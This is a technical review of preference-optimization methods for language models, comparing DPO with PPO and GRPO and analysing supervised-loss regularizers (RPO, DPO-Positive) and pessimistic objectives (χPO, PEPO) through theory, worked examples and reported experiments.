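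In one of their safety comparisons, PPO and DPO appear to have been trained on different data, which makes the comparison less fair than it looks. The main results give PPO a safety rate of 99.5% and DPO 95.8%, with PPO's responses much more helpful. The DPO figures match a run on only the pairs with one safe and one unsafe response, while PPO's match a run on all the data. This filtering removed much of the information about helpfulness. When PPO was also trained on the filtered data, its safety rate was 94.9% and its responses were less helpful than DPO's.

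When both methods used all the data and started from the same safety-tuned model, PPO was still more helpful than DPO and had a much higher safety rate, 99.6% against 71.8%. Four rounds of iterative DPO reached 99.9%, but the responses were less helpful than PPO's.

Neither of these studies compares DPO and PPO at equal KL divergence. They are good evidence that PPO can produce a better final model, but PPO may have used a larger KL budget or stopped closer to its peak performance.

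### DPO and GRPO on a narrow task

*Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (Stylianou, Martinez Nuevo and colleagues, 2026) compares DPO with GRPO on requests such as "make it warmer", which the model had to answer with two numbers that control a loudspeaker's sound. It uses about 90,000 user ratings, rather than a trained reward model, to estimate how often people would choose each setting.

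They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, using β values of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1, and tested them on requests about vocal clarity, which were absent from training. DPO with a low β could produce answers in an invalid format. GRPO kept every answer valid even at β = 0. It sampled new answers during training and gave malformed ones the lowest reward, so it could correct formatting errors as they appeared.

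The same β can produce different amounts of drift in GRPO and DPO. At β = 0, GRPO still learns from the reward, but the standard DPO loss has no gradient. GRPO's success also depended on other settings, such as the number of responses sampled per prompt. At β = 0.5, the smaller model gave valid answers 81% of the time with two responses per prompt and 100% of the time with eight.

GRPO followed by DPO with a relatively high β gave the best results. The model learned the format from GRPO, and DPO then moved its answers closer to the settings that users liked best. The experiment supports the idea that fresh samples reveal errors missing from the preference data, but formatting errors are much easier to detect than most flaws in ordinary text.

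### When the policy or reward model is too limited

Swamy and colleagues propose that reinforcement learning does better because checking a response is easier than generating one. A fairly simple reward model may recognize good responses even when the policy that writes them must be complicated. Razin and colleagues' experiment with routes through graphs counts against one version of this idea, because a model that could not generate correct routes still had an accurate implicit reward. But the experiment did not test whether reinforcement learning would produce a better policy.

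Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) study a more general version of this question in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*. They assume unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, then ask whether each model can represent the right answer.

| What the models can represent | Result |
|---|---|
| Both the true reward and the best policy | RLHF and DPO are equally good |
| The true reward but not the best policy | RLHF is at least as good as DPO |
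| The best policy but not the true reward | DPO is at least as good as RLHF |
| Neither, with equivalent limits on both models | RLHF and DPO are equal, but online DPO can beat both |

A small example shows why DPO can do worse than reward-model reinforcement learning when the policy is too limited. Suppose the reference model gives responses A, B and C probabilities of 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true rewards are 0, 1 and −1. The policy has a single parameter θ. It multiplies the three probabilities by 1, e^θ and e^(3θ), then normalizes them, so it cannot raise B's probability relative to A's without raising C's by a larger factor.

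About 92% of the pairs with two different responses compare A with B. DPO therefore mainly learns to prefer B, and at β = 0.1 its loss is lowest at θ = 4.74. But this policy gives C a probability of 99.8%, so its average reward is about −1. RLHF with the true reward results in θ = 0.43 and an average reward of 0.52, slightly above the reference model's 0.47. RLHF does better because it measures the reward on the responses that the policy would generate.

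Online DPO would nearly solve the problem in this example. Once C became common in the samples, its losses would push θ back down to about 0.47. But Shi and colleagues prove that in some cases a gap remains even with a sampling method designed to make online DPO resemble RLHF.

They also find that RLHF can need less data than DPO when only a few features determine the reward. If k out of d features matter and there are n preference pairs, DPO's estimation error is at least on the order of d/n. A reward learner that selects a small set of features can reduce the error to about k log(d)/n. For d = 10,000, k = 10 and n = 100,000, these values are 0.1 and about 0.0009. The advantage depends on how strongly the reward learner's training favors solutions that use few features, and ordinary reward model training may favor them less.

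### A disputed condition for equivalence

In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trace the problem to the reference model. They argue that DPO and RLHF are equivalent only if RLHF's ideal policy gives the preferred response a higher probability than the rejected one in every pair. This condition can fail when the reference model strongly favors the rejected response.

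For example, suppose raters prefer y⁺ 60% of the time, which corresponds to a reward difference of about 0.4, but the reference model makes y⁻ 100 times as likely as y⁺. At β = 0.1, RLHF's ideal policy multiplies the odds of y⁺ by e⁴, or about 55, so y⁻ is still about 1.8 times as likely as y⁺.

DPO's ideal margin is also 4 in this example, so it leads to the same odds. The algebra behind the equivalence holds whether or not the ideal policy ranks the preferred response first, which makes the "only if" claim doubtful. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF can also favor the rejected response. Their argument shows that a falling DPO loss does not guarantee the right ranking, but it does not show that RLHF would do better.

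They also argue that weak gradients can trap DPO when the reference model ranks a pair very badly. But at the start of training, the sigmoid factor in the gradient is 0.5 for every pair, regardless of how the reference model ranks it. The gradient weakens as the margin grows, but this also happens for well-ranked pairs.

### Distilling an explicit preference model

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) attribute much of the gap to the explicit preference model. They relabeled Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data with a gold reward model and trained Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters. The explicit and implicit models started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint, with identical data and optimizer settings.

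The explicit model estimated preference probabilities more accurately and was better at picking the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the implicit reward is too flexible. When they flipped preference labels at random, the implicit model could memorize the new labels, but the explicit model's accuracy stayed at chance.

Their method, distilled preference probability policy optimization (DP3O), first fits an explicit preference model to the recorded pairs. It then mixes that model's estimate p̂ of the probability that y⁺ wins with the original label:

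q = α + (1 − α)p̂

loss = −q log σ(βm) − (1 − q) log σ(−βm).

At α = 1 this is ordinary DPO, whose best margin is infinite. At smaller values of α, the best margin is finite as long as p̂ is below 1. If p̂ is 0.8 and β is 0.1, the best margin is 13.9 at α = 0 and 22.0 at α = 0.5. DP3O can therefore reduce the pressure to drift as well as pass on better information about preferences. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would help separate these two effects.

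The main experiment used the 2.8B model. The first column of results shows the average of the win rates against the fine-tuned model and against the preferred responses in the data. The last two columns show this average after the researchers randomly reversed some preferences.

| Method | Average win rate | Training time, in hours | Win rate with 30% of preferences reversed | Win rate with 45% reversed |
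|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.3% | 0.92 | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 1.55 | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, third round | 72.7% | 2.67 | 54.4% | 11.3% |

With clean labels, DP3O closed only about half of the win-rate gap to iterative DPO and about a third of the gap in gold reward, although Zhang and colleagues describe the two methods as comparable. Better labels on recorded responses therefore help, but they do not provide all the benefits of new responses. With very noisy labels, iterative DPO did much worse than ordinary DPO, probably because it kept training on labels from an inaccurate preference model.

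DP3O's gains were smaller on larger models trained on UltraFeedback. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.6% for Mistral 7B and 19.3% for Llama 3 8B, compared with 15.1% and 18.2% for DPO. On Llama, DPO had a slightly higher win rate without the length adjustment.

### Where the explanations conflict

In Tang and colleagues' experiment, an explicit preference model had labeled the shuffled data, but offline training on it still did worse than online training on most tasks. This is strong evidence that having an explicit model doesn't fully explain the gap. However, those labels recorded only which response won, whereas DP3O uses the estimated probability of winning, so the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit from richer labels.

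Ivison and colleagues' results suggest that a better reward model does not always improve the policy. Training the reward model on a broader mix of data raised its score on RewardBench, a test of reward models, from 61.0 to 79.8, but PPO's average score fell slightly, from 62.2 to 61.6. A larger reward model trained on the original data raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems, from 53% to 58%, but the overall average by only 0.6 points.

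The reference model's ranking of recorded responses also seems unlikely to be the main cause. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned their reference models on both the preferred and rejected responses, so these models were unlikely to favor the rejected ones systematically, yet online training still had a clear advantage.

Fresh responses and explicit labels probably both contribute. In Lin and colleagues' experiment, further rounds of DPO on new responses helped with either kind of label, but helped more when the labels came from an explicit reward model. A clearer test would compare all four combinations of fixed or fresh responses and implicit or explicit labels at the same KL divergence.

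## Adding a supervised loss on preferred responses

The simplest way to stop preferred responses from becoming less likely is to reward the policy for keeping them likely. The loss for one pair becomes

L_DPO − λ log π(y⁺|x),

where λ sets the weight of the added supervised loss. The original SLiC recipe already contained a term of this kind.

In the earlier example, the gradients of two similar responses have lengths of 1 (preferred) and 2 (rejected) and a cosine of 0.8. At β = 0.1 and a margin of zero, DPO moves the weights along 0.05 times the preferred response's gradient minus 0.05 times the rejected one's. The supervised term adds λ times the preferred response's gradient. The table gives the resulting change in each log-probability per unit of step size.

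| λ | Preferred response | Rejected response | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.03 | −0.12 | +0.09 |
| 0.05 | +0.02 | −0.04 | +0.06 |
| 0.1 | +0.07 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| 0.2 | +0.17 | +0.20 | −0.03 |

When the supervised loss has weight λ = 0.05, the probability of the preferred response rises and that of the rejected response still falls. At λ = 0.2, the probability of the rejected response rises faster than that of the preferred one, so the model unlearns the preference.

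This balance shifts during training because the DPO term weakens as the margin grows, while λ stays fixed. If the gradients in the example never changed, the margin would stop growing at about 16 with λ = 0.05. With unrelated responses, whose gradients are at right angles, the supervised term would widen the margin instead.

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* that, for a single preference pair, changing β only scales the gradient of the DPO loss, whereas adding the supervised term also changes its direction.

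### Deriving the term from a worst-case reward

Liu and colleagues call the supervised loss an adversarial regularizer because they derive it by optimizing the policy against an unfavorable reward function. They derive their method, regularized preference optimization (RPO), in six steps.

1. Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the true reward belongs to a known class of functions with values between 0 and R. The data count against reward functions with a high preference loss L(r), but many others fit about equally well.

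2. A cautious learner judges each policy by a reward function that fits the data but makes the policy look bad. The policy's score is the minimum over r of

   η · (E_π[r] − E_base[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)) + L(r),

   where η sets the strength of the adversary. The baseline policy π_base is there because comparisons reveal only differences between rewards. The learner chooses the policy with the highest score.

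3. The learner can swap the order of the two problems and search for the reward function first. This is valid if the reward class is compact and convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. (A slightly weaker condition than convexity is enough.)

4. For a fixed reward function, the best policy is the one from the DPO derivation, π_opt. Substituting it leaves

   η · E_base[β log Z(x) − r(x,y)] + L(r).

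5. The implicit reward replaces r, so β log Z(x) − r(x,y) becomes −β log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. The reference model's part is constant, which gives

   L_DPO + ηβ · E_base[−log π(y|x)].

6. The distribution of preferred responses in the data serves as the baseline, which makes the last term a supervised loss on those responses with λ = ηβ.

Under these assumptions, RPO has a single-policy guarantee, with a shortfall that shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of pairs. Barla and colleagues note that the guarantee also requires the data to cover the baseline. The preferred responses meet this requirement because no response can be more than twice as common among them as in the full dataset.

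### A counterexample without convexity

Step 3 is doubtful for neural networks, because a network of the same architecture generally cannot represent the average of two networks' rewards exactly. Huang and colleagues prove that the single-policy guarantee can fail without convexity.

The counterexample has two equally likely prompts and a reward class with two functions. One prompt is the four-response problem from the discussion of coverage, and the two reward functions differ on which of its rare responses is the good one. On the other prompt, both functions assign a small reward to the safe response and zero to all others.

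If neither rare response appears in the data, the preference loss is the same for both reward functions. The supervised loss is also the same, because the safe and bad responses each have the same probability under both resulting policies, which differ only in which rare response they favor. The combined loss is therefore the same for both policies at every λ, and the learner may choose the wrong one.

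A larger β stops the wrong policy from favoring the overrated response, but it also keeps the policy so close to the reference model that it misses part of the small reward on the other prompt. With 1,000 preference pairs, the wrong policy falls short of always giving the safe response by about 0.025 even at the best β. Huang and colleagues design a new problem for each dataset size, making the rare responses rarer as the data grow. With 1 million pairs, the shortfall is still about 0.006, so it shrinks by a factor of about 4, whereas at a rate of 1/√N it would shrink by a factor of 32.

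A convex class would solve this problem because it would also contain the average of the two reward functions, which gives both rare responses a reward of 0.5. The average fits the data equally well, but its policy puts less probability on rare responses and more on those in the data, so the supervised loss favors it. With 1,000 pairs and β = 0.05, this policy gives the safe response 99.8% of the time on the four-response prompt, compared with 4% for the wrong policy.

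Huang and colleagues conclude that adding a supervised loss to DPO is not enough to mitigate overoptimization. Their theorem supports the narrower claim that the method has no single-policy guarantee for general reward classes. It does not show that the supervised loss does harm, because plain DPO faces the same tie. A large network also comes much closer to representing the average than a two-member class does, so this failure may be rare in practice. Still, the result does not depend entirely on an unlucky choice between tied policies, since choosing at random would only halve the chance of failure.

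The original worst-case problem in step 2 keeps its guarantee even without convexity. But it is hard to implement for language models, so Liu and colleagues needed the swap.

### Results on chat and reasoning

Liu and colleagues tested RPO on two models of about 7 billion parameters, using the same training setups as the released Zephyr chat models. They trained the Mistral-based model on UltraFeedback and the Gemma-based model on a smaller mixture of preference datasets. They set η to 0.005 and kept DPO's other settings. GPT-4 judged the responses.

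| Measure | Mistral, DPO | Mistral, RPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, RPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of wins, DPO against RPO | 44.0% | 56.0% | 46.0% | 54.0% |
| AlpacaEval 2, length-adjusted win rate | 21.2% | 23.3% | 15.4% | 15.5% |
| AlpacaEval 2, unadjusted win rate | 17.3% | 21.0% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| MT-Bench, a test of conversations (1 to 10) | 7.28 | 7.38 | 7.69 | 7.92 |

RPO did better on every measure, but most of the differences were small. The direct comparisons used 150 prompts, so their standard error is about 4 percentage points. In a separate experiment on the Gemma model, a version of RPO that averages the supervised loss over tokens raised accuracy on GSM8K from 45.3% to 49.9%. It made no difference on one version of a Python programming test and almost none on the harder of two sets of science questions.

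During training, preferred responses stayed notably more likely under RPO than under DPO. Liu and colleagues interpret this as less overoptimization, but quality can improve while preferred responses become less likely, as happened in the Pythia runs. Liu and colleagues report neither KL divergence nor quality at successive checkpoints. Their results are therefore better evidence that RPO modestly improves the final model than that it protects against a later decline in quality.

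The supervised loss had a larger effect in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (Pang, Yuan and colleagues, 2024). Pang and colleagues trained the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to solve problems with known answers. For each GSM8K problem, they sampled 30 solutions and formed up to 10 pairs, each with one solution that reached the right answer and one that didn't. They added a supervised loss on the correct solution, averaged over its tokens, with a weight of 1. The table shows accuracy after one round of training.

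| Training | GSM8K | ARC-Challenge (science questions) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6% | 77.8% | 12.5% |
| Supervised loss only | 65.2% | 79.8% | 16.8% |
| DPO only | 61.8% | 82.8% | 12.4% |
| Supervised training, then DPO | 60.3% | 83.5% | 10.5% |
| DPO and supervised loss together | 73.1% | 84.8% | 17.7% |

Combining DPO with the supervised loss worked best on all three tasks. Supervised training before DPO did not work as well, and on GSM8K and MATH it made the result slightly worse. The correct solutions in the GSM8K pairs became less likely during DPO, especially after earlier supervised training, but more likely when the supervised loss was added. The supervised loss alone raised the probability of wrong solutions almost as much as that of correct ones, which may explain why it did worse than the combination.

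On MATH, however, the combination beat the supervised loss alone by only 0.9 points, so most of its gain over plain DPO on that task could come from imitating correct solutions rather than from making DPO work better.

Pang and colleagues then repeated the process, sampling new solutions from the latest model and using that model as the reference. Accuracy on GSM8K rose to 78.0%, 81.1% and 81.6% in the next three rounds. Doubling the number of pairs in the first round gave only 74.8%, so more data alone did not explain the benefit of a second round.

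These results may not carry over to ordinary preference data. Pang and colleagues caution that almost all their solutions came from the model being trained, so both responses in a pair started with reasonably high probability. They say it is unclear whether the supervised loss is necessary when the responses come from other models, or how the whole method would perform on instructions without a clear best answer.

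### Penalizing only a fall below the reference model

DPO-Positive, which Pal and colleagues introduced in *Smaug*, acts only when the preferred response becomes less likely than under the reference model. Its loss is

−log σ(β(m − α · max(0, log[π_ref(y⁺|x)/π(y⁺|x)]))).

According to *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (2024), Pal and colleagues used values of α from 5 to 500. The table shows the effect at β = 0.1 and α = 5.

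| Change in log-probability of the preferred response | Change for the rejected response | DPO loss | DPO-Positive loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | −10 | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| −10 | −30 | 0.127 | 3.049 |
| −10 | −80 | 0.001 | 0.127 |

DPO-Positive distinguishes between the first two rows, which DPO treats as equally good. But the last row shows that the policy can still compensate for a less likely preferred response by making the rejected one even less likely. *Rethinking DPO* points out that the loss still reaches its minimum whenever the rejected response's probability goes to zero and the preferred response keeps some positive probability. In the paper's experiments, rejected responses dominated training with DPO-Positive much as they do with DPO, which can make responses outside the data more likely.

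*Rethinking DPO* also argues that the penalty becomes substantial only when the preferred response's probability approaches zero. This seems too pessimistic for large α. The penalty depends on the ratio of the preferred response's probability to its reference probability. At α = 50 and β = 0.1, halving the preferred response's probability lowers the value inside the sigmoid by 3.5.

### The cost of the term and the choice of weight

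An ordinary supervised loss always pushes the preferred response's probability up, because it reaches its minimum only when that probability is 1. This rules out many of the policies that the preference loss allows, but only by treating every unseen response as worse than the preferred ones. In the earlier example where two raters disagreed about y₁ and y₂ and nobody judged y₃, any positive λ gives a single optimal policy, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The policy would learn to avoid y₃ even if it were the best response.

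A preferred response only has to be better than the one it was paired with, and a capable policy may already write something better than both. The supervised term can therefore keep the model close to mediocre responses. Pang and colleagues largely avoided this problem because they could check that the preferred solutions had the right answers. A heavy weight on this term is more likely to do harm on open-ended tasks, where Shi and colleagues found that the highest likelihoods did not give the best results.

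DPO-Positive is less restrictive because its penalty disappears once the preferred response is at least as likely as it is under the reference model. But if the preferred responses are typical of what the reference model writes, Rafailov and colleagues' argument about falling likelihoods applies, and the penalty will discourage even useful changes.

Published weights are hard to compare because some methods sum the supervised loss over tokens and others average it. For a 200-token response, Pang and colleagues' weight of 1 on the average equals a weight of 0.005 on the sum. With their β of 0.1, this is 10% of the factor that multiplies DPO's gradient at the start of training. In Liu and colleagues' formula, the corresponding share is 2η, or only 1%.

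Recent ablations suggest that the best weight is often small or moderate:

- *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) tested weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 with DPO. The best result on AlpacaEval 2 came at 0.03. The researchers stopped at 0.5 because the supervised and preference terms were then about equal at the start of training, although equal losses do not imply equal gradients.
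- *PhysMoDPO* (2026) tested weights of 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10 in a model that generates human-like motion. A standard measure of the distance between generated and real motion fell from 5.28 without the term to 1.17 at a weight of 2, then rose to 2.29 at 10. Too much weight was still better than none, but this is a different kind of model, so the numbers do not transfer to language models.
- *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) found that the effect depended on the task in models that process images and text. The supervised loss made training more stable but could cause overfitting on simple examples.

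*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) used a larger weight of 0.5 when training Qwen3.5-4B on 549 preference pairs, but still reports a loss of capability on some tasks. Keeping the probability of preferred responses high does not necessarily protect abilities that those responses do not exercise.

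## Objectives that penalize uncertain responses

A supervised loss keeps preferred responses likely, but it does not distinguish rewards that the data support well from those that rest on a few comparisons. Pessimistic methods make this distinction by scoring each response with a cautious lower estimate of its reward.

Barla and colleagues explain the idea with two responses, one of which has a slightly higher but much less certain estimated reward. Suppose raters compare responses A and B with the same third response, and A wins 3 of 4 comparisons while B wins 70 of 100. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the estimated reward relative to the third response is log(3/1) = 1.10 for A and log(70/30) = 0.85 for B, with standard errors of about 1.2 and 0.2. If the reference model gives A and B the same probability, DPO's ideal policy at β = 0.1 makes A about 12 times as likely as B. A cautious learner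 could instead score each response one standard error below its estimate, which gives −0.06 for A and 0.63 for B. The ideal policy would then make B more than 900 times as likely as A.

Caution matters more when there are many responses to choose from. If 100 responses are all as good as the one they compete with, and each is compared four times, about six will win all four comparisons by chance. A policy that maximizes the estimated reward will concentrate on those six.

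### χPO changes one function in the DPO loss

Huang and colleagues build pessimism into the penalty for leaving the reference model. Their method, χPO, adds the chi-squared divergence, which measures how poorly the data cover the policy's responses, to the usual KL divergence. Let z = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x). The combined penalty is the average over the reference model's responses of

f(z) = ½(z − 1)² + z log z,

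where the first term gives the chi-squared divergence and the second gives the KL divergence.

The derivation follows the same route as DPO's. For one prompt, the best policy maximizes the expected reward minus β times the penalty. Adding a little probability to response y changes the expected reward in proportion to r(x,y) and the penalty in proportion to the derivative f′(z). At the best policy, r(x,y) − βf′(z) must be equal for all responses, because otherwise moving probability from one response to another would improve the objective. Since f′(z) = (z − 1) + (log z + 1) = z + log z,

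r(x,y) = β(z + log z) + a constant for the prompt.

The constant cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses to the same prompt, so the loss for one pair is

−log σ( clip[βφ(z⁺) − βφ(z⁻)] ), with φ(z) = z + log z.

DPO uses log z instead of the link function φ(z) and has no clipping. Clipping keeps the difference between −2R and 2R, where R is the largest possible true reward. Outside that range the gradient is zero, so the loss no longer increases the difference.

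The KL term is still needed because, with the chi-squared divergence alone, the best policy can give some responses a probability of exactly zero, and the equation for the reward fails for those responses. This can happen because f′(z) = z − 1 remains finite as z approaches zero. The KL term prevents this by adding log z, which falls without limit near zero. Huang and colleagues obtain the same guarantee when they multiply log z by any positive number up to 1.

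| Policy's probability relative to the reference model's (z) | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | 10 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log z, used in DPO | −4.6 | −2.3 | 0 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| z + log z, used in χPO | −4.6 | −2.2 | 1 | 12.3 | 104.6 |

The two functions differ mainly for responses that become more likely. χPO reaches a given implicit reward at a much smaller z, so it can fit the same preference with much less drift from the reference model.

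The χPO and DPO link functions are almost the same for responses that become less likely. If the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses fall by 10 and 30, respectively, the χPO and DPO losses are both 0.127 at β = 0.1. The earlier example of an unjudged third response is also unchanged, because all policies that make the two judged responses equally likely still have the same loss. The new link function alone does not stop likelihood displacement or determine the probability of unseen responses. χPO's protection against these problems comes from further assumptions.

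### What the theorem promises

Huang and colleagues assume that the model can represent the best policy. They also assume that, for every policy the learner could output, the implicit rewards of any two responses to the same prompt differ by at most V. As a result, no response can become more than roughly V/β times as likely as it is under the reference model. Developers can measure and control V, for example by clipping.

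Let n be the number of preference pairs, C the coverage coefficient of a comparison policy, |Π| the number of policies the learner can choose from, and δ the allowed probability of failure. Define

ε² = V² · exp(4R) · log(|Π|/δ) / n.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the average true reward of χPO's policy falls short of the comparison policy's by at most a constant times

ε√C + βC + ε²/β.

The first term is the error in the learned reward on the comparison policy's responses. It shrinks as the data grow and is larger if the data cover those responses poorly. The second term is the bias from also penalizing good policies that differ from the reference model. The third term is the overoptimization error, which is the gain the policy can still get from mistaken rewards despite the penalty.

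C describes only the comparison policy, so this is a single-policy guarantee. The learned policy's coverage coefficient, C_learned, does not appear in the bound. Reward errors can make the learned policy look better by about ε√C_learned, while the penalty subtracts about βC_learned. The difference is at most ε²/(4β), however poorly the data cover the learned policy. A KL penalty grows too slowly with C_learned to provide such a limit.

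The next table shows the trade-off that β controls, for ε = 0.05 and C = 4, ignoring constant factors.

| β | 0.005 | 0.025 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward error, ε√C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Bias, βC | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Overoptimization error, ε²/β | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Sum | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.53 |

The sum is smallest at β = ε/√C. Developers cannot calculate this value because they do not know which good policy the data cover, and Huang and colleagues say it is unclear how to choose the best β from data. Setting β = ε gives a guarantee against every comparison policy at once, but the bound then grows with C rather than √C, and the sum in this example would be 0.35.

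The four-response problem from the discussion of coverage shows how the penalties behave when the learned reward is wrong. In that problem, the learner overrates a rare response, and the safe response would earn 0.5. The table gives the average true reward of each method's ideal policy for that mistaken reward, again with 1,000 preference pairs.

| β | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
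| DPO | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.37 |
| χPO | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.31 |

χPO does well when β is small, and at larger values it is more cautious than it needs to be. DPO's policy collapses onto the overrated response when β is below about 1/(2 log n), or 0.07 here. A thousand times as much data would only halve this threshold, whereas χPO's β can shrink in proportion to 1/√n, a factor of about 32. The price of caution is that χPO would also earn about 0.50 at β = 0.05 if the learner had guessed right, when DPO would earn 0.98.

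Huang and colleagues also propose an iterative version for preferences that do not follow the Bradley–Terry model. It fits a preference model to the data, then repeatedly updates the policy to beat its current version under the same combined penalty. Its guarantee requires more coverage than that of the non-iterative version, because for any policy, the data must cover another policy that beats it about as often as any policy could.

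### χPO on Reddit summaries

To test χPO, Huang and colleagues trained a fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the TL;DR data. GPT-4o compared its summaries with a baseline's. DPO and χPO used the same learning rate and other common settings. The table gives win rates at the end of training, with standard errors over three random seeds.

| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% ± 1.3 | 55.8% ± 2.1 |
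| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% ± 0.6 | 50.3% ± 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% ± 1.6 | 38.0% ± 0.7 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% ± 1.6 | 14.7% ± 3.9 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% ± 2.3 | 3.4% ± 1.5 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% ± 0.8 | 0.5% ± 0.2 |

The difference at β = 0.005 is far too large to be noise, and it matches the theory's prediction that χPO tolerates a small β. In a run evaluated every 250 steps, DPO's win rate peaked after about half an epoch and then fell, while χPO's rose and leveled off.

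However, the two methods' best results are nearly equal, so the experiment shows that χPO is harder to overtrain, not that it produces better summaries. χPO's win rate also fell by 8 points between two and four epochs at β = 0.05, which could reflect overoptimization or ordinary overfitting to repeated pairs. At the same β, χPO stayed much closer to the reference model than DPO did, so DPO with a larger β might have closed some of the gap in the longer runs. Comparing the methods at equal KL divergence would show whether χPO degrades less because its drift is less harmful or because it drifts less.

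### PEPO uses disagreement between models

χPO estimates uncertainty from the reference model's probabilities, which works only if that model resembles the source of the data. PEPO, the method of Barla and colleagues, instead trains several models on different data and trusts a response only as far as the least favorable model does. It works as follows:

1. Split the preference pairs into L disjoint subsets of equal size.
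2. Train a separate low-rank adapter on each subset. All L members of the ensemble share the same frozen base model.
3. Use the loss −log σ(βm + λ) for each pair, where λ is a positive shift. A member then reaches the same predicted probability of winning with a smaller margin m.
4. Give each response the lowest probability that any member assigns to it, then rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. (The exact version first puts the members' implicit rewards for a prompt on a common scale.)

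In the theory, λ depends on how often raters compared two responses. It replaces the observed share of wins, w/N, with w/(N + 2). For response A in the opening example, 3/4 becomes 3/6, so the estimated reward drops from 1.10 to 0. For response B, 70/100 becomes 70/102, so it drops only from 0.85 to 0.78. But Barla and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for every pair in their language-model experiments, so λ did not depend on how well the responses had been tested. They regard the minimum over members as the main source of pessimism and report that changing λ made no substantial difference.

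To see how the minimum works, suppose two members give three responses the following probabilities.

| Response | First member | Second member | Minimum | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20% |
| B | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 60% |
| C | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 20% |

The first member strongly favors A, but B becomes the most likely response because both members rate it reasonably high. This step would not remove an error that all members share. For example, if preferred responses are slightly longer in every subset, each member can learn to favor longer responses.

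The rescaling requires a sum over all possible responses, which is impossible to compute for a language model. Rejection sampling avoids the sum by drawing a response from one member and accepting it with a probability equal to the minimum divided by that member's probability. In the example, it accepts half of all draws. The other option is to take the minimum separately for each token and rescale over the vocabulary, without rejecting any draws. Barla and colleagues prove that the token-level version is even more pessimistic, because different members can assign the lowest probability at different tokens.

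### PEPO's guarantee and experiments

In the tabular setting, with |X| prompts and |A| responses, PEPO's shortfall on the RLHF objective with the true reward is, ignoring logarithmic factors, at most on the order of

√( C · exp(R) · |X| · |A|² · log(1/δ) / N ),

where N is the number of pairs. C is again the coverage coefficient of the comparison policy, but relative to the distribution that actually produced the data. PEPO needs to know neither that distribution nor C. A second bound shrinks as 1/(βN) and can be tighter when β is large.

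The factor |A|² makes the bound numerically useless for language models, which have astronomically many possible responses. The theory also requires at least 3.5 · log(|X||A|²/δ) ensemble members. For a single prompt with 10⁴⁷ possible responses and a 5% chance of failure, that is about 770 members, while the experiments used two to four. Adding members leaves each one with fewer pairs to learn from, so a larger ensemble is not necessarily better.

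A simulation with three responses tests PEPO's advantage over χPO more directly. The data came from a distribution that gave the best response a probability of 93%, but the reference model gave it only 0.025%. χPO treated the best response as highly uncertain and failed to choose it, while PEPO chose it once the dataset was large enough. When the reference model matched the data distribution, both methods beat DPO.

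Barla and colleagues then used UltraFeedback to compare the token-level version of PEPO with χPO and with DPO plus a supervised loss. The table gives each method's AlpacaEval 2 win rate at its best epoch against the model before preference training.

| Model | PEPO | χPO | DPO plus supervised loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.1% ± 1.5 | 70.7% ± 1.6 | 69.7% ± 1.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 87.2% ± 1.2 | 82.8% ± 1.3 | 72.4% ± 1.6 |

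PEPO's lead is larger than the variation between prompts would easily explain, but each method had only one training run per model. The settings may also have favored PEPO, because Barla and colleagues tried several ensemble sizes for it but used fixed coefficients for both rivals. Their supervised loss covered both preferred and rejected responses, to estimate the data distribution, whereas Liu and colleagues used only the preferred ones. The last column therefore does not show how well Liu and colleagues' published method would have done.

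With at least three ensemble members for Llama, or two for the 7-billion-parameter models, PEPO's win rate rose during training and then stabilized, whereas DPO's rose and fell. Part of this stability could come from shorter training, because at the same batch size each of the L members makes 1/L as many updates per epoch as the DPO model. Plotting win rate against the number of updates or KL divergence would separate this effect from that of pessimism. Averaging the members' probabilities instead of taking their minimum would test whether the minimum is necessary.

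The adapters increase memory use only modestly because they are small compared with the base model they share. Training can finish sooner if the members run in parallel. With four members on separate GPUs, an epoch on Llama took 0.90 hours instead of 3.61.

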